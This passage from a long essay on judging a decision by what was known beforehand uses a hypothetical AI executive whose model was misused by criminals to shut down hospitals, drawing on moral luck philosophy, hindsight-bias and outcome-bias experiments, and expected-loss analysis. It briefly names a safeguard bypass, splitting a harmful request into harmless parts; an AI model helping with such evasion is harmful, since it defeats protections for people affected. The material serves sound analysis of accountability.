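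An inquiry could take a year to work out how much the model, the gap in the safeguards and the hospitals' old software each contributed to the deaths. It would need the answer to divide up the compensation but, if Talbert is right, not to judge how blameworthy Ames is.

### Being blameworthy and facing blame

In *The Case Against Moral Luck*, Enoch and Marmor try to explain why outcomes seem to matter even though, in their view, they do not. In their example, Arnold and Brian both drive home drunk and run a red light. Arnold meets nobody, but Brian kills a pedestrian.

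The claim that Brian did something worse than Arnold can mean that the whole event was worse, in the way that an earthquake is worse if it kills more people. Nobody disputes this, and it doesn't involve moral luck. The claim can also mean that Brian is more blameworthy. Enoch and Marmor argue that this doesn't follow from the fact that Brian committed a killing and Arnold did not, because any action has many true descriptions and we don't hold people morally responsible under all of them. If the pedestrian had been about to invent a cure for AIDS, Brian would also have deprived millions of a cure, but we would be very reluctant to hold him morally responsible for their deaths. Defenders of moral luck therefore have to explain why Brian is to blame for a killing and not just for drunken driving, which is the point in dispute.

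This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Nagel's remark about what a person "has done" settles the matter. Ames released the model that shut down the hospitals. But the same act can also be described as releasing a model without the testing that staff had asked for, and Boyd did that too.

Enoch and Marmor then distinguish blameworthiness from *blame-related reactions*, such as punishment, public condemnation and remorse. Which reactions are justified depends partly on how blameworthy someone is, but also on other considerations, such as deterrence, how dangerous the person is and what attitude society needs to express. Two equally blameworthy people may therefore call for different treatment. Nelkin reports one reason for this, which the philosopher Henning Jensen gave in 1984. Everyone takes some risks, so treating everyone who does so harshly would set a standard of care too strict for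 people to live by. On this view, the public can treat Boyd less harshly than Ames without thinking that Boyd is less blameworthy.

Remorse is harder to explain in this way, because almost everyone thinks Brian ought to feel worse than Arnold. Enoch and Marmor suggest that much of the feeling comes from doubt. After an accident, you can always wonder whether you were more reckless than you thought. They support this with a case that removes the doubt. A hundred people will die unless you pull the right one of two handles, and you know nothing about which it is. You guess, and they die. Enoch and Marmor find it far less clear that you ought to feel agent-regret here, and they would call self-reproach irrational. If they are right, the special regret of people who cause harm does not show that the harm made them more blameworthy. (Wojtowicz, who thinks agent-regret need not involve fault, could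 accept that conclusion while rejecting their explanation of the feeling.)

The distinction is hard to apply to resentment. Some philosophers, following P. F. Strawson, think that to be blameworthy is just to be a fitting target for reactions like resentment. Enoch and Marmor answer that such reactions are fitting because the person is blameworthy, rather than the reverse. They add that even Strawson's followers must pick out a core set of reactions, because otherwise they could never criticise any reaction. Punishment could fall outside that core, but resentment would surely be inside it, and the families resent Ames more than anyone resents Boyd. The main difficulty for a sceptic is having to tell the families that their extra resentment is understandable but that Ames does not deserve it.

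Enoch and Marmor assume that the Control Principle is plausible enough for us to need very strong reasons to give it up, but they do not try to prove the principle. They challenge defenders of moral luck to find two cases that differ only by luck, in which one person is clearly more blameworthy and has not just caused something worse or been treated more harshly.

### Guilt, resentment and ordinary control

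The legal philosopher Michael Moore thinks our feelings supply those reasons. As Nelkin reports, he points out that we resent people who succeed in causing harm more than those who fail, and feel guiltier when we cause harm ourselves. When we make a decision, we also feel that its consequences affect the moral quality of our choice. Moore argues that the best explanation of these feelings is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy.

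The strength of an argument of this kind depends on how much better its explanation is than the alternatives. Enoch and Marmor have offered one alternative, and the experiments on ordinary judgment described in the third step suggest more. As for Moore's third observation, consequences do matter when we choose, but only those we can foresee at that point, and these were the same for Ames and Boyd.

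Moore also questions the meanings of "luck" and "control" in the Control Principle. In ordinary speech, he says, luck is something freakish, well outside the normal run of events. We don't call a gunman lucky to hit his target because no hurricane-force wind blew the bullet away. Tiffany quotes Moore's example of a killer who checks every bullet, tests the pistol, cuts the victim off from help and puts the gun to his head. The killer controls the death in any normal sense, though he doesn't control everything that might have prevented it. Tiffany adds the example of a builder who recklessly throws debris from a roof onto a busy pavement. The builder can hardly claim that he had no control over whether anyone got hurt, since he could have stopped throwing.

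Ames is more like the builder than the killer. Ames did not want anyone to die, but could have waited two weeks, and the attack was the kind of event that the staff had given a one-in-fifty chance. Moore's argument is a good reply to an executive who says, "It was out of my hands." It is less useful for distinguishing Ames from Boyd, who could also have avoided harm by waiting. Even if we define control generously, the only difference between them is the criminals' choice of target.

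Michael Otsuka avoids this problem by replacing the Control Principle. In Nelkin's summary, he holds that people are blameworthy only if they had enough control to have been entirely blameless. If they did, the harm they do can increase the blame. He uses a distinction, borrowed from debates about equality, between *option luck*, which is how a risk turns out when someone should have anticipated it and could have declined it, and *brute luck*, which is all other luck. A careful driver who hits a dog that runs into the road has had bad brute luck and deserves no blame. A reckless driver who hits a dog has had bad option luck, and Otsuka thinks the dog's owner may reasonably resent him more than the owner of a dog he missed could.

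On this view, Ames could have avoided all blame by granting the two weeks, but took a chance instead. The view has some appeal because it means nobody becomes blameworthy by luck alone, but Boyd took the same chance. Nelkin replies to Otsuka that the greater resentment may be understandable without being justified, and that the reckless driver may be responsible for more without being more blameworthy. By this point, each side is largely repeating its judgment about the original cases.

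### Does the Control Principle prove too much?

Defenders also use Nagel's shrinking area of agency to make a more ambitious argument against the sceptics. Applied consistently, the Control Principle implies that nobody is to blame for anything. Most people reject that conclusion, so they must let luck in circumstances or character affect blame, and then they have no good reason to exclude luck in results.

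Robert Hartman made the argument more precise in *In Defense of Moral Luck* (2017). Hartman's example, as Nelkin describes it, has three would-be murderers, each with the same plan and a single chance to fire. Sneezy sneezes and never pulls the trigger. Off-Target fires, but a bird blocks the bullet. Bulls-Eye fires and kills. Hartman says that Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target, although only luck separates them. Since Off-Target differs from Bulls-Eye in much the same way, we have reason to think that Off-Target is less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye.

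Suppose Cole, who runs a third company, also refuses the two weeks but gets appendicitis just before signing the release, and a deputy grants the extra time. Cole is then in the same position as Sneezy. If Cole deserves less blame than Boyd, luck affects blame, and Hartman will ask why it shouldn't also separate Boyd from Ames. But it isn't obvious that Cole deserves less. Nelkin makes the same reply about Sneezy, who may be just as blameworthy as Off-Target. The intuition that circumstances matter is much stronger for Nagel's Nazi collaborator and the counterpart who moved to Argentina. But those two men led different lives, so their case is a much weaker parallel for Boyd and Ames, who did exactly the same thing.

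Zimmerman accepts that no kind of luck may affect blame, with the possible exception of luck in some traits essential to who a person is. He holds that how blameworthy people are depends on how ready they are to act wrongly in other circumstances, even if they never do anything wrong. In his example, a man who is too deaf to hear someone's insults, but would have shot the person if he had heard them, is as blameworthy as a man who heard them and fired. Khoury points out that for nearly any act, good or bad, there are some circumstances in which each of us would have done it, so this view makes everyone both maximally blameworthy and maximally praiseworthy. An inquiry could not use such a standard, because it would have to count a bus driver who would have rushed the release, had he run an AI company, as no less blameworthy than Ames. Some people accept views like this because fairness seems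 to require them, but Hartman argues in *Against Luck-Free Moral Responsibility* that it does not.

Most sceptics stop earlier and base blame on the will alone. Circumstances and character can change what someone intends, they argue, but results come after the intention and leave it unchanged. Tiffany objects that this argument assumes its conclusion, that only the will matters to blame. Tiffany also describes two women who resolve to kill the same victim. The police arrest one on unrelated charges when she has only begun to study the victim's routine. The other fires and misses. Their wills seem equally bad, but Tiffany finds it deeply counterintuitive to blame them equally. Enoch and Marmor admit that drawing the line is a serious problem. They say that if we have no more control over pulling a trigger than over where the bullet goes, their case collapses, and so does morality as a whole.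 They think there must be some distinction between the two, even if it is rough and vague.

A vague line is good enough for Ames and Boyd, because wherever it falls, the refusal of the two weeks is on one side and the criminals' choice of target is on the other. Sceptics can also do without the Control Principle. Khoury imagines a philosophy student, Ari, who thinks two negligent drivers are equally blameworthy even though only one killed somebody. When his professor tells him that he must be relying on the Control Principle, Ari disagrees and says his reason is that the drivers were equally negligent. He can accept that luck helped to form their characters. The objection that the Control Principle proves too much doesn't apply to Ari's view or to Talbert's argument, because neither relies on control.

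### Two ways of letting the result in

Defenders still need to explain how a result that comes after a choice could change what the chooser deserves. Gerald Lang offers an explanation in *Strokes of Luck* (2021). In one example, Akira and Dylan both want to harm strangers, and each presses one of two buttons at random, knowing only that either will injure someone. Akira's button breaks a person's arm, and Dylan's kills ten people. Lang says that Dylan is more blameworthy because Dylan's intention was worse. On his account, how bad an intention was depends partly on what it led to.

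Dylan's intention was certainly more unfortunate, but it showed no more contempt for strangers than Akira's did. Ames and Boyd could have turned down their staff in identical emails. On Lang's view, Ames's email would still have expressed something worse, though no one could have found this out by comparing the two. This is hard to believe unless you are already convinced that Ames deserves more blame.

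Berman (2021), in *Blameworthiness, Desert, and Luck*, instead separates blameworthiness from desert, which both sides usually treat as one idea. He uses "blameworthiness" more narrowly than usual, to mean being liable to blame. Someone liable to blame has lost a protection, so others may now treat them in ways that would otherwise be wrong. Desert supplies a positive reason for treating them in those ways. Berman proposes that results do not affect whether a person is liable to blame, but do affect how much blame, and how severe, the person is liable to.

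So Ames and Boyd both lost their protection when they refused the two weeks, and the deaths then justify a harsher reproach for Ames. This view fits a common reaction better than Lang's account does, and it doesn't require finding a hidden difference between two identical emails. Sceptics will still object, because Berman still lets luck affect how much blame people deserve.

### Verdicts written in advance

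People who blame Ames more after terrible news need not be just reacting to it. As the two sealed opinions of Ames showed, anybody can state the verdict for each outcome before the news arrives. The later judgment follows from that conditional one, so Nagel calls it "objective and timeless."

This answers the charge that defenders' verdicts are only passing emotions, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are correct. A football fan can announce before a match that the referee will be a disgrace if his team loses, and still be wrong. The board member who seals two opinions of Ames could mean only that Ames will have helped to cause patients' deaths if they die, which any sceptic could accept. If the board member means that Ames will also deserve more blame, that is the claim in dispute, and it is no easier to prove on the Monday than in the spring.

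It is still useful for a judge to write the conditional verdict down. Nagel suggests that Gauguin's, if it were a moral verdict, would have to be that success will justify leaving his family and failure will make it unforgivable. The equivalent for Ames is that refusing the two weeks is fine if nobody attacks and unforgivable if somebody does. Few people would sign that in advance, because anyone who thinks the refusal would be unforgivable after an attack will want to forbid it before one. They are more likely to sign a verdict that the refusal is wrong either way and worse if somebody dies, and anyone who signs that has also agreed to blame Boyd.

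### What a judge should do about Ames and Boyd

A judge who is sceptical of resultant moral luck would assess how careless the refusal was without considering the attack, and would blame both executives equally. A judge who believes in it would start with the same assessment, then blame Ames more because of the deaths. But that judge would still have no reason to excuse Boyd, who was at fault even though no harm occurred.

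The two sides agree even more if neither executive was at fault. Suppose the staff had finished their tests and the release was a reasonable risk. Enoch and Marmor say that someone who takes a justified gamble is not to blame if it goes badly, and many defenders of moral luck would agree. Tiffany counts actual harm toward blame only if the person had enough control over it, for example by intending it or being wilfully reckless about it. Berman holds that a bad result cannot make someone liable to blame if they were not already. The important exception is Nagel, who thinks a result can turn a favourable verdict on a political gamble into an unfavourable one. For almost everyone else, a judge has to find a fault before the size of the harm can matter.

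When there is a fault, the sceptics have the better case for this pair. The defenders' best evidence is resentment, which has other explanations, and neither Lang nor Berman shows why a decision by criminals should change what Ames deserves for refusing two weeks of tests. This doesn't prove the sceptics right, and thoughtful people will still feel that the deaths must count. A judge who is unsure can state how much blame the refusal would deserve whatever happened next, and list any added blame for the deaths separately. Readers who reject moral luck can then ignore the addition, and nobody will mistake it for a finding about how careless Ames was.

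### Where the dispute matters less

The two sides disagree only about blame. Both can accept the first step's conclusions about how the outcome bears on whether the release was wrong and whether Ames should stay.

Sceptics can also accept that luck decides who loses money. Enoch and Marmor give the example of an investor who makes a sound decision and loses her money. She doesn't deserve criticism, but she isn't entitled to her money back either. They treat who should bear the costs of risky activities as a question of distributive justice, which involves separate considerations such as giving people the right incentives. So Ames can lose a bonus without being any more blameworthy than Boyd. But Enoch argues in *Luck Between Morality, Law, and Justice* that if there is no moral luck, there should be no legal luck. Anyone who agrees with him has to ask why the law should demand more from Ames's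 company than from Boyd's when both ran the same risk.

Punishment depends more on this dispute. Courts in the United States punish murder more severely than attempted murder, but Nelkin notes that the Model Penal Code, a model for American criminal law, prescribes the same punishment for at least some crimes whether they succeed or fail. Suppose prosecutors charge Ames over the deaths. If the sentence is meant to give Ames what Ames deserves, a longer sentence than Boyd would get for the same recklessness is justified only if there is resultant moral luck. If the sentence is meant to deter other executives, the extra length may be justified without resultant moral luck, but the court then has to show that punishing the unlucky more heavily deters better than punishing everyone who takes the same risk.

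## Third step: recover what could be known at the time

Judges who disagree about resultant moral luck still have to start by working out how good or bad the decision was when Ames made it. By the time an inquiry meets, everyone on it knows about the attack. Psychologists have measured two ways in which that knowledge distorts judgment.

*Hindsight bias* is overestimating how likely or foreseeable an outcome was because you know it happened. An inquiry member who reads the safety staff's one-in-fifty estimate after the attack may feel that the danger was obviously much greater. *Outcome bias* is rating the same decision as better or worse because of how it turned out. A member could accept the one-in-fifty estimate and still think worse of the release because patients died. A reliable record of the odds protects against hindsight bias but does much less about outcome bias, so reviewers need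 a separate safeguard against the latter.

### What people think they would have foreseen

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper reprinted in 2003, Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of events they were unlikely to know about, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same account plus a sentence giving the war's outcome, which was different for each group. These students also estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

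Students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. A false report also raised the estimates. Students who had read that the Gurkas won put the chance of a Gurka victory at 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among students who had read no ending. Across all the events Fischhoff used, reporting an outcome made it seem more likely in all 24 comparisons. It raised the estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points and roughly doubled the odds.

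The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses." In one set of students, those who had read that the British won rated the importance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read that the Gurkas won rated it at 4.11. Something similar could happen to an inquiry reading Ames's emails. A message about weak safeguards will seem the most important in the file, although on the Monday it was one of hundreds.

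Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they had not known the ending. Knowing it still raised their estimates of its likelihood by 9.2 points, which was not significantly less than without that instruction. When he asked students to guess the estimates of other people who didn't know the ending, the increase was 8.7 points. An outcome can be legitimate evidence about the odds, but these students were trying to ignore it and mostly could not. So an inquiry member who sincerely promises to ignore the attack may still be influenced by it.

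Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's online atlas of replications, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The successful one repeated the version in which people try to ignore the ending. So hindsight bias may be weaker or less reliable than its fame suggests when people read short accounts of obscure events. Experiments about accidents are more relevant to someone reviewing an accident.

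### Precautions before and after a flood

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether hindsight makes reasonable precautions look inadequate. They played 76 Stanford students one of three half-hour recordings about a city that had built a drawbridge. An operator could watch the river in winter, when the bridge was not in use, and raise it if a flood threatened. Some students heard a planning hearing and decided whether the city should pay for an operator. Others heard a trial held after the city had decided against an operator, debris had jammed under the bridge, and flooding had damaged a bakery. They decided whether the city had been negligent. The witnesses and the evidence about the risk were otherwise closely matched.

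Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) reports that 24% of the students at the hearing, before the flood, were in favour of paying for an operator. The rest thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the expense. At the trial, after the flood, 56.9% thought the city should have paid. Some of the difference could come from sympathy for the baker, whom the students at the hearing never heard about. But the students at the trial also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood, as hindsight bias would predict.

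All the students had to apply the same legal rule, known as the Hand formula after the American judge who stated it. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Because P is in the formula, a small error about the odds can reverse the verdict. Suppose that waiting two weeks would have cost Ames's company and its users $30 million and would have closed the hole, and that a crude valuation puts the harm from a serious attack at $1 billion. At odds of one in fifty, the expected loss is $20 million, so the release was not negligent. If knowledge of the attack doubles the odds in a juror's mind, P rises to just under 4% and the expected loss to about $39 million. Ames is now negligent, although the juror has applied the rule correctly. (Fischhoff did not test any outcome that seemed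 as unlikely as 2% beforehand, so the doubling is only an illustration. In his data, reports of unlikely outcomes changed people's estimates the most.)

The third recording of the trial tested a remedy by having the judge warn the students about hindsight and tell them to consider the other ways things could have turned out, as the city had needed to. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of students who had heard no warning. Kamin and Rachlinski also review earlier attempts to remove the bias by urging people to try harder, paying them for unbiased answers or telling them the bias exists. None of these attempts worked.

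### The same odds and a different rating

In Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), the reader always knows the odds. In their best-known case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

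Twenty students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although both versions gave the same 8% risk and Baron and Hershey had asked the students to evaluate the quality of the thinking. When the researchers questioned the last eight students afterwards, seven said that outcomes should not count, but all seven had shown the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but those four had also rated successful decisions higher.

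Perhaps the students suspected that a physician whose patient died had missed something. Baron and Hershey therefore tried gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, where the person choosing could not have overlooked anything. One man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to +30, people rated his choice at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. In another experiment, the outcome also biased predictions of how competent a physician would be in future, even though someone else had performed the operation. A board deciding whether Ames should stay could make the same mistake.

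In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the first experiment online with 692 people, showing each person only one outcome per decision. The bias was larger than in the original, and it appeared even among people who said outcomes should not count.

More recently, *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) included the surgery case in a long survey of 2,058 Americans. The average rating was 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died. When the same people answered again a few weeks later, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04. But the survey's wording changed the odds as well as the outcome, so this isn't a straightforward replication. People who read about the success learned that 8% of patients die from the operation, while people who read about the death learned that 2% do.

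So these people were not rating the same decision. The difference in risk probably doesn't explain the result, because it should have pushed the ratings the other way. An operation is a better choice at a 2% risk than at an 8% risk, yet people rated the safer choice lower when it ended badly. The survey is good evidence that outcomes influence ratings, but the difference of 0.78 does not measure how much they influence ratings of the same decision. The original experiment and the 2023 replication are better sources for that estimate.

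### Seeing one driver or both

Most people in these experiments judged one outcome without seeing the alternative, as people usually do in life. Philosophers tend to compare two cases directly, as with Ames and Boyd. In *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, Kneer and Skoczen describe two careful drivers, Frank and Su. A child jumps in front of Frank's car and dies, while Su gets to work without incident. When each person reads about only one driver, people blame Frank more than Su. But in earlier work from 2019, Kneer and Edouard Machery found that when people see two such cases side by side, the vast majority judge the two agents identically.

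Kneer and Skoczen also tested how the outcome affects people who see only one case. In their first experiment, 169 people read about Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer whose workers live beside a river that flooded two years ago. This year she expects no flood and spends the money for flood protection on new kitchens. Some read that the river stayed low, others that a flood killed a worker and his two children. Those who read about the flood thought Ms Russel had less reason to feel safe, considered her more negligent and blamed her more. The first two judgments statistically accounted for nearly all of the extra blame. These readers also thought the flood had been objectively more likely, but that judgment and the one about negligence accounted for only about a third of the extra punishment they thought she deserved.

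These results weaken Michael Moore's argument that people who cause harm must be more blameworthy because we resent them more. Much of the extra blame seems to come from misjudging the odds, and most people give it up when they can compare the lucky and unlucky agents. Moore could reply that punishment is different, and Kneer and Skoczen agree that its sensitivity to outcomes is not just a bias. Majority opinion also doesn't settle what anyone deserves, but the results make it harder to claim that ordinary morality clearly favours blaming Ames more than Boyd.

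### When a language model writes the lesson

Companies increasingly use language models to summarise incidents and draft reviews, but it is unclear whether the models share these biases. Using the Twin-2K-500 survey, Toubia and colleagues had a model simulate each participant from that person's other answers. The simulated people approved of the surgery whether or not the patient died, which might suggest that the outcome did not bias the model. But they were also far more willing than real people to accept a risky vaccine, so they may just have trusted doctors more.

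Some AI agents write themselves lessons after each task and read them before the next one. In October 2026, Nakayashiki's *Lessons from Luck* tested whether a lesson from an unlucky failure could make a later decision worse. The test used 256 imaginary office tasks, such as exporting sales records, each with two tools that did the same job at the same cost. A log of hundreds of runs showed that one tool was more reliable. In the key condition, an agent chose the more reliable tool, but the tool failed because of a temporary error. A model then wrote a lesson from this run. A fresh session of the same model read the log, the result of the last run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

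After the chance failure, models that had read the lesson chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for models given an irrelevant note instead. The log was the same in both cases and still favoured the better tool. When the last run had succeeded, models that had read the lesson chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time, so the lesson did harm only in combination with news of the failure.

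Some of these choices may have been reasonable. In half of the tasks, the log included a line saying that failures were independent one-off events, and the effect was about 4 percentage points. In the other half, the effect was about 18 points, but without that line it could be reasonable to suspect that the better tool had developed a fault. Lucky successes had almost no effect. When the worse tool happened to work, models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note.

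The eleven models differed greatly. After a chance failure, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time when it had the lesson, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 described the failure as "expected variance" and added that the failure did not show the choice was wrong.

Nakayashiki tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. Adding three sentences that told the model to judge the decision on what was known before the outcome cut the overall rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using one instruction for both successes and failures, with permission to say nothing needed to change, cut it to 3.1%. Neither change helped every model. For Mistral Large 4, the rate went from 16.9% to 18.4% with the added sentences and to 15.2% with the single instruction. Nakayashiki did not test whether the changes would also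 stop models from learning a lesson when a tool really had broken.

The experiment involved choosing between two office tools, with one lesson at a time in invented settings, which is very different from judging a chief executive. But it gives a reason to be careful with the wording of companies' incident review forms. The original instruction told the model to work out why the attempt had failed and how to prevent such failures. Nakayashiki suggests, without having tested it, that this wording assumes someone was at fault. A form that includes the question "What did Ames get wrong?" makes the same assumption. A reviewer can adapt the experiment by giving the model the same file twice, once with the attack and once with a quiet year, and comparing the two drafts. Any criticism of the decision itself that appears in only one draft needs a reason that someone could have given on the Monday.

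### Fix the decision and its date

Since good intentions and warnings do so little, reviewers need a procedure that limits what the outcome can influence. They start by writing down who decided what, and when. For Ames, they could write, "On Monday, Ames approved the release and refused the safety staff's request for two more weeks." Evidence that arrived after Monday doesn't count for or against that decision.

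Each later choice should be judged by what could be known when it was made. If an outside researcher had reported the hole on Thursday, leaving the model online over the weekend would have been a separate decision. The report would count in judging that decision, but not what Ames did on Monday.

Dates matter especially in AI because expert opinion can change within months. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts on November 10, 2026, in its "Q3.5 Timelines Update". Every forecaster in the update now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the revision, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. The main new evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one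 laboratory.

Suppose that in January 2026 the head of a foundation put most of its money into safety research that would take four years to produce results. By December this may look complacent. To judge the decision fairly, a reviewer has to find out what forecasters had published by that January, including where they disagreed, and what anyone could then have known about AI's effect on research. The revised forecast from November came too late to count as part of that evidence. It is relevant to whether the foundation should change its plans now, and if the foundation carries on regardless, that is a new decision to be judged by what is known when it is made. Because the revision is a forecast rather than an outcome, it does not yet show that the January plan was a mistake.

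None of the experiments tested this safeguard on its own. The case for it is that without a date, nobody can say which evidence came too late. It works badly when a decision has no clear date. For example, Ames might have promised investors the previous autumn that the release would come in spring, so that by the Monday a delay would have done far more damage. Reviewers who looked only at the final signature would miss the choice that mattered most, so they should list both decisions.

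### List the options and collect the documents

The reviewers should next list what Ames could have done on the Monday: release the model to everyone, release it to a few trusted customers, wait two weeks, or cancel it. The list should contain options that somebody raised at the time or that a competent person in the job would have considered. Baron and Hershey point out that you can always say someone should have considered more options or gathered more information, whether the outcome was good or bad, but a bad outcome makes the criticism more noticeable. The reviewers can therefore check each option by asking whether they would have put it on a list for Boyd. This check won't help if people inside the company had already narrowed the choice. If every paper for the board presented a choice between releasing now and going bankrupt, the reviewers will have to find out whether those were the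 only options.

Reviewers should then collect documents dated before the attack and rely on them more than on interviews. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth studied people who had predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the participants tried to recall their predictions. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. A member of Ames's staff who says "I always thought this would happen" may likewise be sincere and wrong, so an email from the week before the release is better evidence.

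The most useful document is a risk estimate dated before the outcome. Kneer and Skoczen compared three ways of reducing the effect of outcomes on people's judgments. Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the outcome helped somewhat, as did asking them to imagine other outcomes. Having an expert state how likely the harm had been beforehand worked best. The safety staff's one-in-fifty estimate could serve as that statement for Ames. If there is no such estimate, an inquiry may hire an expert to produce one. An expert who knows about the attack is as open to hindsight bias as anybody else, so the expert should, if possible, work from the old test results without learning what happened.

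Written records can mislead too. A company may have lost the inconvenient ones, or its lawyers may have drafted them with an inquiry in mind. Even an honest archive misleads if people search it only for warnings about what went wrong. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Before the event, the signal lies among many others that point elsewhere. Reviewers should collect all the serious warnings that reached Ames in, say, the previous six months, including those about dangers that never materialised. Ignoring one of three warnings looks bad, but if there were two hundred, all equally urgent, the reviewers have to explain how Ames could have picked out the right one.

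### Record the dissent and the missing tests

Reviewers should list dissent separately, because a summary of the majority view would leave it out. The list should record who objected, when, to whom, and what they predicted. "The safeguards may fail" is a weaker warning than "a criminal could get past the filter by splitting a request into harmless parts," and someone who objected because the model might give poor medical advice did not predict the attack. Reviewers should copy each objection in its original words, since a paraphrase written after the attack is likely to make it sound more prescient than it was.

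The other list covers tests that nobody ran. The file on Ames would record that the staff asked for two weeks to attack the safeguards, what they expected to learn, and that Ames refused. It should not claim that the tests would have found the hole unless there is evidence beyond the criminals' having found it. The sixth step covers whether Ames had a duty to find out more, because that question concerns the quality of Ames's reasoning.

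The support for these lists is indirect. Fischhoff's students changed their minds about which facts mattered once they knew the ending, so it makes sense to record the facts in a form that hindsight cannot alter. But no experiment described here shows that lists of dissent make verdicts fairer, and the lists could make verdicts harsher. Almost any large release has opponents, but people look for them only after a failure. Boyd's staff gave the same warnings, and if nobody compiles a list for Boyd, Ames will seem to have ignored unusually clear advice.

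### Have others rate the decision without the result

The best protection is to give the file to people who don't know what happened, because the outcome can't influence their judgment. The students at Kamin and Rachlinski's planning hearing were in effect in this position, and they judged the city much less harshly than the jurors did. For Ames, the file would contain the options, the test results, the one-in-fifty estimate and the objections, with nothing later than the Monday. The raters would state how likely they thought serious harm was, which option they would have chosen, and whether Ames's choice was reasonable.

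After a famous disaster, it is hard to find people who don't know the outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors judge the defendant's care before they hear about the harm, but they point out that jurors would almost certainly guess there had been an accident. People asked to take part in an inquiry could guess too, because, as Baron and Hershey remark, we don't usually set up commissions to investigate policies that turned out well. To make guessing harder, reviewers can remove the names, change details that don't affect the risk, and mix the file with files on similar releases that went smoothly, including Boyd's. The most reliable method is for a company to have outsiders rate its major decisions soon after it makes them, before anyone knows how they will turn out, but somebody has to arrange this in advance.

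If all the raters already know about the attack, they can rate the decision under both outcomes. Each rater writes one assessment supposing that criminals used the model to shut down the hospitals and another supposing that nobody attacked, and has to justify any difference between the two. Kneer and Machery's side-by-side comparisons support this method, since most people who saw both cases judged them alike. But it does not always work. Baron and Hershey's first twenty students rated both versions of each decision, well apart in the questionnaire, and rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs and lower in 9%. The two outcomes should probably go on the same page.

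Raters can also treat Ames and Boyd equally and still misjudge them both. A rater who knows about the attack may decide that the chance of harm was really one in five, apply that figure to both results, and condemn both executives. Comparing the results doesn't correct this error about the odds. Raters should therefore settle the probability first, from documents dated before the release, and only then compare the two results. To depart from the staff's estimate of one in fifty, they should have to cite something that was in the file on the Monday.

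## Fourth step: compare the expected effects of the options

Once the reviewers have a record of the Monday, they can ask whether another option had better expected effects than the one Ames chose. To apply this standard, they need to know how likely each important outcome was under each option, and how good or bad it would have been.

### The chance of an outcome if someone makes the choice

The probability that matters is the chance of an outcome if the leader makes the choice. Statisticians call it an *interventional probability* and write it as

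P(outcome | do(choice))

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. As *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) explains, do(choice) means that someone fixes the choice from outside. This removes the influence of whatever normally leads people to make that choice and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. P(outcome | do(choice)) can differ greatly from P(outcome | choice), which is how often the outcome occurs among people who make the choice.

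Suppose companies have built 200 models, and half of them alarmed the testers. An alarming model has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if the company releases it at once, and a 10% chance if the company delays. For the other models, the chances are 2% and 1%. Delay halves the risk for every model. But companies mostly delay the models that worry them, so they delay 90 of the alarming ones and only 10 of the others. Disasters then follow about 9% of the delayed releases and about 4% of the immediate ones. Anyone who looked only at these frequencies would conclude that delay made disasters more likely. If companies had to delay every model, disasters would follow 5.5% of releases, and if they had to release every model at once, disasters would follow 11%.

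The testers' alarm confounds the comparison because it is associated with both the delay and the disaster. Doctors face the same problem when they compare treatments. *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings* (2018) gives the example of two treatments for kidney stones. Patient records show which group recovered more often, but we want to know what would happen if every patient took the first treatment, and what would happen if every patient took the second. We can find out with a randomised trial because chance decides who gets which treatment. AI releases aren't randomised, so reviewers have to compare models that had similar test results, and for a new kind of model there may be very few.

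### Release or delay

In a simple example, Drew runs a company with a new model that may have a hidden flaw. On the evidence in the file, the chance of a flaw is 10%. A flawed model has a 50% chance of causing a disaster if released. If Drew delays, the company has an 80% chance of finding and removing any flaw before release. The harm from a disaster is 100, and the harm from the delay is 3, including what users lose by waiting. The units don't matter, because only the ratio of the two harms affects the comparison.

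| | Release now | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the released model has the flaw | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of disaster | 5% | 1% |
| Expected loss from disaster | 5 | 1 |
| Cost of delay | 0 | 3 |
| Total expected loss | 5 | 4 |

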